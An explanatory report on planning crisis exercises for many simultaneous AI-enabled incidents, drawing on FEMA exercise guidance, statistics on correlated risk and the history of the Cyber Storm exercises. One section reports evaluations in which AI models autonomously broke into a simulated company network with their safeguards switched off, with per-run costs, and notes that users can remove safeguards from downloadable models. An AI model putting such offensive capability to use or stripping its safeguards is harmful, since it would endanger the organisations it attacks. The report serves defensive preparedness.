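# Designing crisis exercises for many simultaneous AI-enabled incidents

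## What is a crisis exercise, and why are simultaneous incidents a special test?

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which officials, emergency workers or company staff respond to an invented emergency. Governments and companies run exercises to test their plans, teach people their roles, and find gaps while mistakes do little harm. Exercises range from a morning's discussion among a dozen people around a table to operations that last for days and send out real crews.

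Most exercises rehearse one emergency at a time. Real emergencies sometimes happen at the same time, and artificial intelligence makes that more likely, partly because many organisations rely on the same few models. An AI-enabled incident is a harmful event in which an AI system is the attacker's tool, the part that fails, or the reason for a change that causes a failure. For example, a criminal might use a model to break into a hospital's network, or AI dispatch software might start sending ambulances to the wrong streets. An AI model might also find a flaw in a common program, leading the maker to rush out a fix that crashes its customers' computers. An ordinary password theft at an AI company does not count, because no AI system played any of these roles.

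### Tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US government's help in disasters, publishes the standard American guide to running exercises, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It covers seven types of exercise, from lecture-style seminars to drills of a single task. Tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises are the types commonly used to rehearse a whole emergency.

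In a tabletop exercise, participants sit together and talk through their response to a scenario and problems presented by a facilitator. Nobody is blamed for a wrong answer, and no crews or equipment are sent out. The World Health Organization's definition, quoted in the German Federal Ministry of Health's *5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise Manual*, describes the setting as "informal, stress-free". HDIAC (2023), a US defence information centre, held a tabletop exercise in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, about a "dirty bomb" that spread a chemical plume over a federal research site. More than 50 people from over 20 city, state, federal and military organisations discussed how neighbouring jurisdictions would help each other and who should get protective equipment first. Such a discussion can reveal that two agencies both expect to be in charge, but it cannot show how long protective suits take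 to arrive or how people perform under stress.

A functional exercise runs in real time. People do their actual coordination work from their usual posts, but the movement of crews and equipment is simulated. ASEAN (2020), the association of Southeast Asian states, describes it in its health emergency guidance as a test of an organisation's response under time pressure. Planners can find coordination failures, such as a duty officer who cannot reach the ministry or a request that two offices each leave to the other, but not equipment failures, such as a generator that does not start.

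For that they need a full-scale exercise, which also deploys people and equipment in the field. WHO describes these as typically large events over several days that assess most of an emergency system's functions at once. They are also the most expensive kind, which matters for simultaneous incidents. A city can send its hazardous-materials team to one staged spill, but staging twenty would take twenty sites, with safety staff at each, and would pull crews away from real calls. In a functional exercise, the organisers can add a twentieth spill with little more than a phone call. That makes it well suited to rehearsing many incidents, though it can't show whether the crews could get there.

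### One exercise from planning to corrective action

FEMA illustrates parts of its method with a hazardous-materials spill in the fictional "Central City".

The planning team begins by turning the priorities of the city's senior leaders into objectives that an observer can check. In Central City, staff must receive, write and send a public alert through the city's own notification system within 15 minutes of first hearing about the spill. The team also sets capability targets, which are the levels of performance the city wants to reach. FEMA's sample target is to assess, contain and begin to clean up releases from a certain number of sites within a certain number of hours, and each city fills in the numbers. A city that enters 20 sites will rehearse something quite different from the single spill rehearsed by a city that enters one.

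Up to five planning meetings follow. The planners usually do not play, since they know the plot. For a functional or full-scale exercise, their main product is the master scenario events list, a timeline of what should happen. Some entries are injects, pieces of scenario news that players receive, and others are actions the planners expect from the players. The planners also write contingency injects to use if the players miss a step on which an objective depends. Each inject has a time, a sender, a recipient, a message and an expected response. In an inject for Central City, a railway worker might phone the fire service at 10:05 to report a leaking tank car.

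Exercise control runs the scenario, sends the injects and records what players do. Some controllers sit in a "simulation cell" and play everyone who is not taking part, such as the railway, the governor's office or a television reporter. Another keeps the facts consistent, so that the fire service is not told the leak is chlorine while the hospital is told it is ammonia. If players act sooner than expected, controllers note the time and let them carry on. Evaluators watch each location and compare what they see with a written guide.

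Suppose the alert takes 40 minutes. The players discuss what went well and badly in a hotwash, a meeting held as soon as play ends. The evaluators then reconstruct the sequence of events and look for the underlying cause. Perhaps the fire service and the environment office each waited for the other to approve the wording. That finding goes into the after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and what should change. At a further meeting, the organisations agree on corrective actions, which are specific changes with an owner and a deadline.

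FEMA's sample corrective action is a seminar to clear up confusion among the organisations that respond to hazardous spills. Holding the seminar would be weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because only another exercise or a real spill would show whether the alert now goes out in 15 minutes. FEMA does tell organisations to track each corrective action to completion and to check the ones they have carried out.

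The method is still in use. In June 2026 FEMA published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) to extend its approval to collect exercise paperwork. FEMA expected 253 state, local and tribal governments to submit 471 documents a year, including after-action reports, which some federal grants require.

### Four situations that look alike at first

Incidents are concurrent if they need a response at the same time, even if nothing connects them. Responders should act differently depending on whether the incidents are connected.

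Sometimes simultaneous incidents are unrelated. For example, Central City's spill happens on the same afternoon that a burst pipe floods the hospital basement. Solving one helps with the other only by freeing some people.

Correlated incidents tend to happen together because they share a cause or a weakness. For example, a hundred firms might run the same accounting program with the same flaw, and several unconnected criminal gangs might learn of it in the same week. An hour spent finding the common cause may then do more good than an hour spent on any one victim, because a single repair protects the firms the gangs have not reached yet.

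In a cascading failure, one system's failure brings down others that depend on it. GAO's *Disaster Preparedness* (2006), a study by the US Congress's audit office of how hospitals and nursing homes coped with hurricanes, describes a Florida hospital that had arranged its evacuation transport through the local emergency operations centre. When the hurricane destroyed the centre, the hospital lost that arrangement too. The order of repair matters because fixing the dependent system first achieves little.

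Finally, a single actor may run one campaign against many targets. In 2020 intruders broke into SolarWinds, a company that sells software for managing computer networks. According to Chief Executive's *Preparing For The Big One*, the attack exposed 18,000 customers, and the intruders compromised slightly more than 100 of them. Every exposed customer had reason to find out whether it had been compromised, so the demand for investigators came from all 18,000. An adversary running such a campaign can also watch the response and change course, so a public warning that helps the victims informs the attacker too.

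The four situations overlap. A campaign is a deliberate form of correlation, and any incident can set off a cascade. In the first hours, responders often cannot tell which situation they face, and an AI-enabled incident can be part of any of the four.

### What simultaneous incidents strain

Whatever the connection, concurrency presses on four things: scarce specialists, the shared picture of events, authority over priorities, and public communication.

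When many incidents happen at once, specialists are the first resource to run out or become exhausted. During a single incident, there are usually rested specialists to call in. Emergency planners use the term surge capacity for the extra skilled people and equipment they can bring in when demand jumps. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, lists access to backup resources and effective incident response among the factors that determine how fast a firm recovers from a cyberattack. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, GAO found that a 153-bed Mississippi hospital was treating about 500 patients a day, compared with its usual 130. At one hospital in the state, the "storm team", staff who stay on site through a hurricane, remained for 14 days because the relief staff could not take over. Another hospital had told its storm team to pack for three or four days.

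A shared picture of events is harder to build during simultaneous incidents because reports arrive from many places, in different words, through channels that may have failed. GAO describes a Florida nursing home that sent an employee by car to the emergency operations centre because the phones did not work. In cyber incidents, legal confidentiality can also keep reports apart. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) found that insured victims call a hotline, and that in the United States an outside lawyer tends to answer. Communications between lawyer and client are confidential by law. This is sensible for one victim facing lawsuits, but when the same flaw affects twenty victims, it may prevent anyone outside the law firms from comparing their accounts and seeing that they match.

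When many incidents happen at once, someone has to decide which get help first. This triage is routine inside a hospital, where doctors have the authority to do it, but there may be no one with that authority across twenty companies or two government departments. During Hurricane Katrina, the Coast Guard evacuated about 9,400 people from hospitals and nursing homes, but at first nobody coordinated its transport with the Defense Department's. The federal system for moving patients started at airports and had no ambulances to bring people there. When GAO called this a limitation, the Defense Department objected that short-distance transport was a job for state and local governments. The two still disagreed in 2006, the year after the hurricane.

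When many incidents happen at once, public communication gets slower and more contradictory. If one team writes the alerts in turn and takes Central City's full 15 minutes for each, the twentieth goes out after five hours. Adding writers solves the delay, but a resident may then hear from one that the water is safe and from another that it is not. Officials who suspect that the incidents share a cause may be wrong if they name a product too early, but if they wait, its other users stay exposed.

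### Why twenty sound plans can fail together

The hospitals and nursing homes that GAO studied had plans that included contracts with transport companies, but several facilities in the same community had contracts with the same companies. GAO judged that this arrangement might be enough for small evacuations, but it did not work when many facilities had to move at once. DomPrep, a trade journal for emergency managers, describes the same pattern among bus and ambulance firms that promised their services to many nursing homes. California Healthline's *Report Faults Nursing Home Evacuation Plans* summarises a study of 20 nursing homes, 13 of which evacuated before the hurricanes struck. One problem in those evacuations was that contracted buses were not available.

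The contracts were all genuine, and each home could have rehearsed its own evacuation successfully. An exercise inside one organisation cannot reveal this kind of fault, because it lies in what the neighbours are counting on. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), the US standards institute's exercise guide for computer emergencies, deliberately covers events for single organisations and excludes large ones involving several.

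Officials in Mississippi did better when they ran short of ambulances. A national company under contract sent vehicles from Texas and Alabama, which worked because those ambulances were outside the affected area. A flaw in widely used software, or in an AI model that companies everywhere have built into their products, leaves no unaffected area to draw help from. A response firm in Texas will be taking calls about the same flaw from its own clients.

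Woods and Böhme's figures suggest how much organisations depend on the same cyber incident response firms. The lists of approved firms that 24 insurers publish for their customers had 480 entries but only 151 different firms, so the average firm appeared on about three lists, and a minority of firms won most of the work. The lists date from 2021 and don't include how many clients a firm can serve at once, which planners would most like to know. Suppose that twenty organisations rely on one firm with five teams, each able to help one organisation at a time. Each organisation phones the firm in its own exercise, the firm answers, and the evaluators record this as a strength. If all twenty phone during a real crisis, fifteen will have to wait. An exercise will expose this shortage only if more than five of the organisations take part together and exercise control limits the firm to its five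 teams.

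## How could AI cause many incidents at once?

If twenty organisations call the same response firm in one week, their incidents probably share a cause. AI makes shared causes more common. One attacker can use it to work on many targets at the same time, the same newly found flaw can be present in thousands of offices, and unconnected businesses can rely on the same model.

### Cheap attacks that run in parallel

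Breaking into a company's network takes skill, so in the past a group needed more skilled people to attack more companies at once. AI reduces that need, because an attacker who can run one copy of a model can pay to run fifty.

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's models could, without human help, compromise Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, according to the institute's blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, as Thesis9's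 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports. Earlier in the year, the first model to finish an older AI Security Institute test network succeeded in only 3 of 10 tries.

At $168 a run, fifty networks would cost $8,400. The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security staff defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Real systems are harder to attack. In the security firm Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the very hardest (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). But a low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. If defenders stopped nine attempts in ten, an attacker who tried 500 networks would still get into about 50 of them, for roughly $84,000.

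Safeguards may not hold attackers back for long either. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, and users can then remove the safeguards. In 2025 these downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in the AI Security Institute's tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in hacking ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

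As attacks become easier to carry out, responders can also infer less from the size of an emergency about who caused it. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with an imagined day in 2030 when power, banking and phones fail together. Officials in the scenario doubt that a single adversary could have managed it. The essay argues that AI may put such attacks within reach of terrorist groups and even individuals, so breadth alone would no longer suggest a hostile state.

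The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) from CrowdStrike, a large security company, describes a criminal group that compromised more than 300 software dependencies in 24 hours. Dependencies are ready-made components that other programs build on, so compromising one can expose many organisations. Ordinary scripts can do much of this work, so the case is better evidence of how many targets one group can reach than of what AI added.

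### Flaws found faster than people fix them

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use. Researchers and companies record the ones they find in a public catalogue, and on 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for the year. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, compares this with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific, also points to cleared backlogs, more advisories from the code-sharing site GitHub, and growth in the amount of software.

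Microsoft's monthly security updates have grown sharply. In October 2026 the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). In November it fixed another 1,093, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many.

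Microsoft can assign staff to fix the flaws its tools find, but much of the world's shared software depends on small teams or volunteers who can't do the same. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and its partners use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the results. On 2 November the ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed and 217 as fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares that ledger with the September version and reports that in eight weeks Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws and recorded 15 more fixes.

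The true gap is smaller than those figures suggest. VulnCheck's search found 442 catalogue entries credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without those fixes appearing in the ledger. But Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand.

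An unfixed software flaw harms nobody until someone uses it, but it exposes everyone who runs the program on the same day. According to KIberblick, CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks on flaws with public, working demonstration code began within 48 hours of the code's publication. Otherwise unrelated victims may therefore all ask for help in the same two days. A rushed repair that crashes customers' computers can also cause many requests for help at once.

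### One model behind many organisations

Suppose forty hospitals buy AI scheduling software from six suppliers, and five of the suppliers send their requests to the same model. If that model goes down, most of the hospitals lose their scheduling in the same minute. The health ministry might not expect this, because it sees six different products.

An outage is obvious, but an update that makes a shared model slightly worse at one task could spread bad advice for days before anyone compared results. Switching to another provider is a sensible plan for one customer, but if every customer switches on the same morning, the second provider may fail under the load, turning a correlated failure into a cascading one. Responders could also lose the software they use to sort reports if it runs on the affected model.

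Attackers have begun to target the components that connect businesses to models. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including agents and the gateways that companies use to reach their models. It saw attackers use 10 of these flaws against its decoy computers (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). According to CrowdStrike, a group linked to North Korea put a malicious package into 131 trusted AI frameworks from Mastra, whose tools developers use to build AI agents.

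These cases show that attackers target shared AI components. In none of them did one model's failure stop many essential services, so the case for this mechanism rests more on reasoning than on experience. The size of the danger depends on how many of an organisation's suppliers rely on the same model, which the organisation can't learn from its own contracts.

### Different models, same mistakes

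Spreading customers across several models helps only if the models fail in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. The researchers used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

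On the second leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On the first, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or were built on the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A planner who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will see fewer mistakes, but the two models may have a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes in common.

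Some of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people taking the same test would also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. This matters little for emergency planning, because a question that misleads every model is a shared cause of error whatever makes it misleading.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected everywhere. When each firm picked a model at random to rank the applicants, around 20% were rejected everywhere. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were a poor fit. Even so, firms that decide separately can end up rejecting many of the same applicants when they rely on AI models.

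Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that reached the same conclusion about more capable models. The models in both studies are now old, and answering exam questions is very different from running a hospital's dispatch system. The results are a reason not to count a second model as a full backup, but they do not measure how often two models would fail together in service.

### Reports that swamp responders

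AI also affects the response by adding to what responders must read. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck analysts had reviewed more than 17,800 pieces of public exploit code and write-ups about new flaws by mid-August 2026, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. The most frequent reason for rejecting an item is that it contains no exploit code. Fake code written by AI is now common, particularly for high-profile flaws, so it arrives when responders most need accurate information.

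Accurate reports of software flaws can overwhelm people too, because each one takes time to handle. Anthropic notes that volunteer maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI-written reports and now receive good ones. In October 2026, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, changed its rules so that reports of minor flaws go to a public list where more people can help. More than 90% of the reports in recent years were graded below the two most serious levels. Of the 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck.

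Suppose that 20 organisations report genuine incidents during a crisis and an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each report. The checks would take five hours. If 380 false or trivial reports arrive with them, checking all 400 would take 100 hours, and the last genuine victim may be near the end of the queue. Public rumours would add to the work, since officials have to check a false report of poisoned water before they can deny it.

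### Why the average misleads

Suppose a national response team looks after 50 organisations, and each has a 2% chance of an incident in any week. The expected number of incidents is 50 × 0.02 = 1 a week, whether or not the incidents have anything to do with each other. The difference lies in the spread around that average, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation. For n organisations that each have probability p, with correlation r between any two of them:

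variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. With no correlation, the variance is 0.98 and the standard deviation is about 0.99. With a correlation of 0.2, the bracket becomes 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the variance rises to 10.58 and the standard deviation to about 3.25. At that correlation, if one organisation has an incident, the chance that any particular other organisation has one in the same week rises from 2% to about 22%.

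The last three rows of the table depend on how incidents bunch together. The assumption here is that the risk is low in most weeks and high in a few (a beta-binomial distribution).

| 50 organisations, 2% weekly risk each | No correlation | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per week | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.99 | 3.25 |
| Weeks with no incident | 36% | 80% |
| Weeks with six or more | 0.05% | 5.9% |
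| Share of incidents beyond a team's limit of three a week | 2% | 56% |

A planner might hire enough people to handle three incidents a week, which is the average plus a margin. If incidents are unrelated, the team will miss about one in fifty. If they are correlated, they will come in bunches, so the same team will sit idle four weeks in five and still miss more than half of all incidents. Months of quiet would give the planner very little evidence about which situation the country is in.

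Sharing responders among more organisations normally solves this problem, because clients tend to need help at different times. For 500 unrelated organisations, the standard deviation falls to about a third of the average. With a correlation of 0.2, it stays at more than three times the average, almost the same as for 50 organisations. A larger pool helps only if it includes organisations that the common cause does not reach, as when ambulances came to Mississippi from Texas.

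The correlation of 0.2 is illustrative, not measured, but the conclusion also holds for much smaller values. A correlation of 0.05 still nearly doubles the standard deviation, to 1.84.

Forecasts of software flaws in 2026 show the risk of planning only for the central estimate. In February, forecasters expected about 60,000 new flaws during the year, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, as Computer Weekly reported. By June the estimate had risen only to 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. The count passed 100,000 in mid-November, which was within the February range but far more than anyone relying on the central estimate had planned for.

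### The case that most incidents will stay small

Many security researchers think the flood of new flaws looks worse than it is, and good data support them. VulnCheck finds that attackers have used 1,363 of the flaws published in 2026, or about 1.4%. That share was 2.7% in late 2023, according to Garrity, and about 200 new flaws came under attack within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find. When Microsoft's October release came out, they had used one of the 1,415 Microsoft flaws in it. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that Cisco researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

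Even a successful campaign may do limited harm. The SolarWinds intruders compromised about 0.6% of the customers they had exposed. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and Garrity argues that giving them early access is more likely to help them than their opponents.

The 1.4% is hard to interpret, however, because more organisations may now issue catalogue entries, which would have increased the number of published flaws even if attacks had not changed. For this reason Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. The number of exploited flaws is rising. Cisco's researchers put the increase at 37% in a year. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's analysts counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025.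 Garrity's figures on early attacks also stop in June, before the largest releases of fixes and before GPT-6.2 Astra.

For simultaneous incidents, the number of exploited flaws matters less than how many organisations share each one. Attackers were already using only one of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, but it was in Outlook and affected editions of Microsoft Office, which many organisations run. The sceptics' figures are a good argument against keeping a huge response force on permanent standby. They are weaker evidence that a bad week won't come, because a long run of quiet weeks is also expected if incidents are correlated, as the table shows.

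## What did the Cyber Storm exercises show about handling many incidents?

Since 2006, the US government has rehearsed its response to large-scale cyberattacks about every two years in a series of national exercises called Cyber Storm. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006), players in the first exercise dealt well with single attacks and to some extent with several, but they treated most of them as "individual and discrete events", even though all the attacks belonged to one campaign. Linking incidents across industries, and between government and business, remained a "major challenge", and coordination became harder as the number of events rose.

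### How the organisers built the 2006 exercise

The department ran the exercise from 6 to 10 February 2006, at a cost of about $3.7 million according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). More than 100 companies, agencies and associations took part from over 60 locations in five countries. By FEMA's definitions it was mostly a functional exercise, although the department called it full-scale. Exercise control simulated the attacks, largely on a separate network, and dealing with physical damage was mostly out of scope.

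The fictional attackers were a loose, well-funded coalition of activists opposed to globalisation. They attacked energy, transport and computing companies while also attacking government systems to slow the response. They also planted believable false stories in the news. Exercise control delivered the plot in more than 700 emails and phone calls, and the players sent one another thousands of messages. The organisers designed the exercise so that players had to pool this scattered information to respond well.

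In one storyline, a state's information security chief discovered that hackers had broken into a database of medical records while state services from welfare to licensing were failing. From within one state, these could have looked like a data theft and an unrelated virus. But the security chief learned from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which state governments exchange warnings about cyberattacks, that six other states had similar problems. The governor concluded from this that the attacks were coordinated and opened the state's emergency operations centre.

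### Why most players missed the links

The national equivalent of that organisation was US-CERT, the department's computer emergency team, which gathered reports and sent out warnings. It was inundated with emails throughout the exercise. Meanwhile the National Cyber Response Coordination Group, a committee of senior officials from federal agencies, had too few technical experts to interpret the incident reports, so it called on US-CERT's staff. The extra work made it harder for US-CERT to expand its main job, which left the team most likely to notice a pattern with less time to look for one.

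This job gets disproportionately harder as the number of incidents grows. If an analyst compares every report with every other, n reports make n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so 20 reports require 190 comparisons and 40 require 780. In practice, analysts take shortcuts, such as sorting reports by the malicious file or internet address involved, but these work only if victims report those details in a comparable form.

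Players also had no agreed way to decide which incidents or sources of information deserved attention first. Players who had not dealt with an organisation before struggled to work out whom to call there. Officials found it hard to pass classified information to people who needed it. When several alerts covered one issue, players were unsure which to follow, and a single problem can then look like several.

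GAO summarises the main finding slightly differently, saying that responders handled multiple attacks to some extent *when* they treated them as separate events. This reading deserves serious consideration, because a company whose computers are locked has to restore them whatever is happening elsewhere. But treating attacks separately doesn't work for other tasks, such as warning the next victim or sending scarce investigators to the intrusion that would reveal how all the others happened.

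### What had changed by 2008

The department turned the eight lessons of 2006 into 66 corrective actions. By mid-2008, GAO had confirmed that the department had completed 42. The department said it had completed one more but gave too little evidence, and it reported 16 as under way with no end date and seven as planned. It had finished nine of the 16 actions meant to improve the linking of incidents. One unfinished action was to fill vacancies at US-CERT, the team that had been inundated.

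Some of the completed actions changed how people worked, such as moving the triage staff into US-CERT's main facility. Others were smaller, such as holding a meeting or researching alternatives to a notification system. The department replied that it had since completed more than 70% of the actions and that end dates did not suit work that depended on outsiders. GAO disagreed because most of the remaining tasks, such as issuing guidance, were finite.

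By then the department had held Cyber Storm II, in March 2008. It cost $6.4 million and simulated attacks on the communications, computing, chemical and transport industries. SC Magazine's *Cyber Storm II exercise shows improvement in preparedness* reported that the acting head of the department's cyber division said the exercise had shown better preparedness than in 2006. GAO staff attended the exercise and interviewed participants, and their findings were more mixed. Participants had a better understanding of who did what, but some had not known that US-CERT had raised its alert level, and one industry participant did not know how to contact US-CERT. Another described cases in which companies gave the department information that seemed never to reach the decision-makers.

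GAO judged that many of these problems resembled those of 2006. It had interviewed only three federal departments, three industry sectors and a body representing the states, and it warned against generalising from these interviews. Still, GAO had not organised the exercise and had no stake in its success. The Department of Homeland Security had planned to publish its own account by the end of 2008, but its *Cyber Storm II Final Report* (2009) is dated July 2009, sixteen months after the exercise.

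### The editions of 2018 and 2020

The sixth exercise took place in April 2018. Before it began, Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the department, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) that the main question was how well the department worked with companies and other agencies. Exercise control would send simulated news articles, social media posts, emails and calls, and events would escalate into a national problem. Manfra wanted a scenario that participants felt unable to handle without contacting others. An exercise designed this way will expose any failure to share information, so findings about sharing partly reflect the design.

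The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a new agency within the department, then took over the series. It postponed the seventh edition from May to August 2020 because of the pandemic. CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2020) describes a simulated attack on three services the internet depends on: the system that turns website names into addresses, the authorities that vouch for a site's identity, and the protocol that routes traffic between networks. In the scenario, two attackers with nation-state skills shared their tools with criminal groups, which used them against many organisations. More than 2,000 players and observers represented about 210 organisations, more than 90 of them private. Twelve partner countries also took part.

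This scenario comes closest to a week of correlated incidents, with several attackers exploiting the same weaknesses for different reasons. Each organisation chose from eight storylines and adapted them to its own systems, and the storylines connected as players contacted one another. CISA concluded that responders can recognise a coordinated campaign only if information is shared widely. Companies and agencies looked to CISA to connect the incidents, but it could do so only if they reported them. Some organisations also found that remote working delayed coordination and made it harder to build a shared picture.

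### The editions of 2022 and 2024

In March 2022, more than 2,000 people rehearsed responding to an attacker who had found a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. The attacker used it to spread ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, through office networks and the systems that run factories and water plants. More than 100 companies, 33 federal departments and agencies, nine states and 15 partner countries took part, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022).

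Escalation went better than before. For the first time in the series, events in the exercise led officials to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the temporary body that runs the federal response to a major cyber incident. But a real group was already working on real problems that week. Planners had not foreseen having two groups at once, and players did not rehearse how the groups would work together. Some companies' senior leaders could not join the exercise because they were busy with real incidents.

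Organisations still struggled to link incidents, even internally. Many victims had trouble in both their office and industrial networks but handled the two separately, because their internal procedures treated them separately. As the attack widened, players often did not know its scope or details, and partly made up for this by watching the exercise's simulated social media. In a real crisis, doing so would expose them to the kind of false stories that the attackers in the 2006 exercise planted.

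CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes the April 2024 exercise, in which more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations took part for three days. Participants came from 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states (as players or observers) and 11 partner countries. In the scenario, a group called the NS9 Snakes exploited badly configured cloud services, the rented computing that many businesses run on. The main target was food and agriculture, and 30 companies from that sector took part. The attack slowed deliveries from manufacturers to shops and made grocers' payment systems fail, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*.

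A shared cloud provider may have trouble spotting a common cause behind its customers' incidents. During the exercise, cloud providers supplied staff to answer customers' calls but received far fewer than they expected. Some customers had their own response teams and may not have needed help, while others had not yet discovered a cloud problem when play ended. Many customers were surprised to learn how little a provider can see of what they store and run. A provider may therefore know that a weakness is widespread without knowing which customers attackers have used it against.

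Victims also had little reason to report. Players who told the government about an incident received no follow-up, and companies worried about legal liability and their reputation. Having to report to several recipients was a further burden. An attack that hits a state's tax, health and transport departments can oblige the state to inform four federal departments. This takes up the victim's time, and no single recipient is sure to hold all the reports. A 2022 law will make some reporting compulsory, but its rules were not yet in force and the exercise left them out.

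Officials also disagreed about how serious the incident was. CISA and the agencies it consulted scored it as High, or orange. The Cyber Response Group, which brings agencies together under the National Security Council, thought it was large enough to be rated Severe, or red. Some important agencies gave no score because they lacked the staff to take part. The Cyber Response Group recommended forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, but the exercise ended before players could see it fully at work.

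These unscripted staff shortages are some of the best evidence in the series about surge capacity. In both 2022 and 2024, people needed for the exercise were busy elsewhere. CISA inferred that similar conflicts could keep agencies from giving a real incident the attention it needs.

CISA planned a tenth Cyber Storm for the autumn of 2026. Its announcement, which HSToday reprinted, said 2,000 participants who own or run essential services, from national companies to local utilities, would take part in a simulated attack that would not touch live systems. The announcement mentions AI risks among the threats facing the country but does not describe the scenario. No public account of how the exercise went seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

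### Which findings came back

The table lists problems that appeared in more than one edition. The 2008 column draws on GAO's interviews and the others on the organisers' reports. A dash means the problem was not among that year's main findings.

| Problem | 2006 | 2008 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing how incidents connect | Players treated most attacks separately | One participant complained of conflicting data in official information | Spotting a campaign depends on wide sharing | Players often did not know the attack's scope | Partner countries knew of each other's incidents but did not understand the whole campaign |
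| Knowing who does what | Players struggled to find the right contacts | Industry was unsure what the federal coordination group did | — | National plan did not fully divide duties between CISA and the FBI | Players did not understand federal coordination well |
| Judging severity and escalating | Few understood what it meant to activate federal groups | Some did not know the alert level had risen | Players suggested changes to incident scoring | Coordination group formed, but thresholds for calls with industry were undefined | Officials disagreed on severity |
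| Getting reports from victims to officials | Companies lacked a good link to the coordination group | Some information seemed not to reach decision-makers | CISA could connect only what victims reported | — | Victims saw little reason to report |
| Passing on sensitive information | Classified material was hard to share | Still hard | — | Agencies released more, but slowly | Officials debated at length over material that was often already public |

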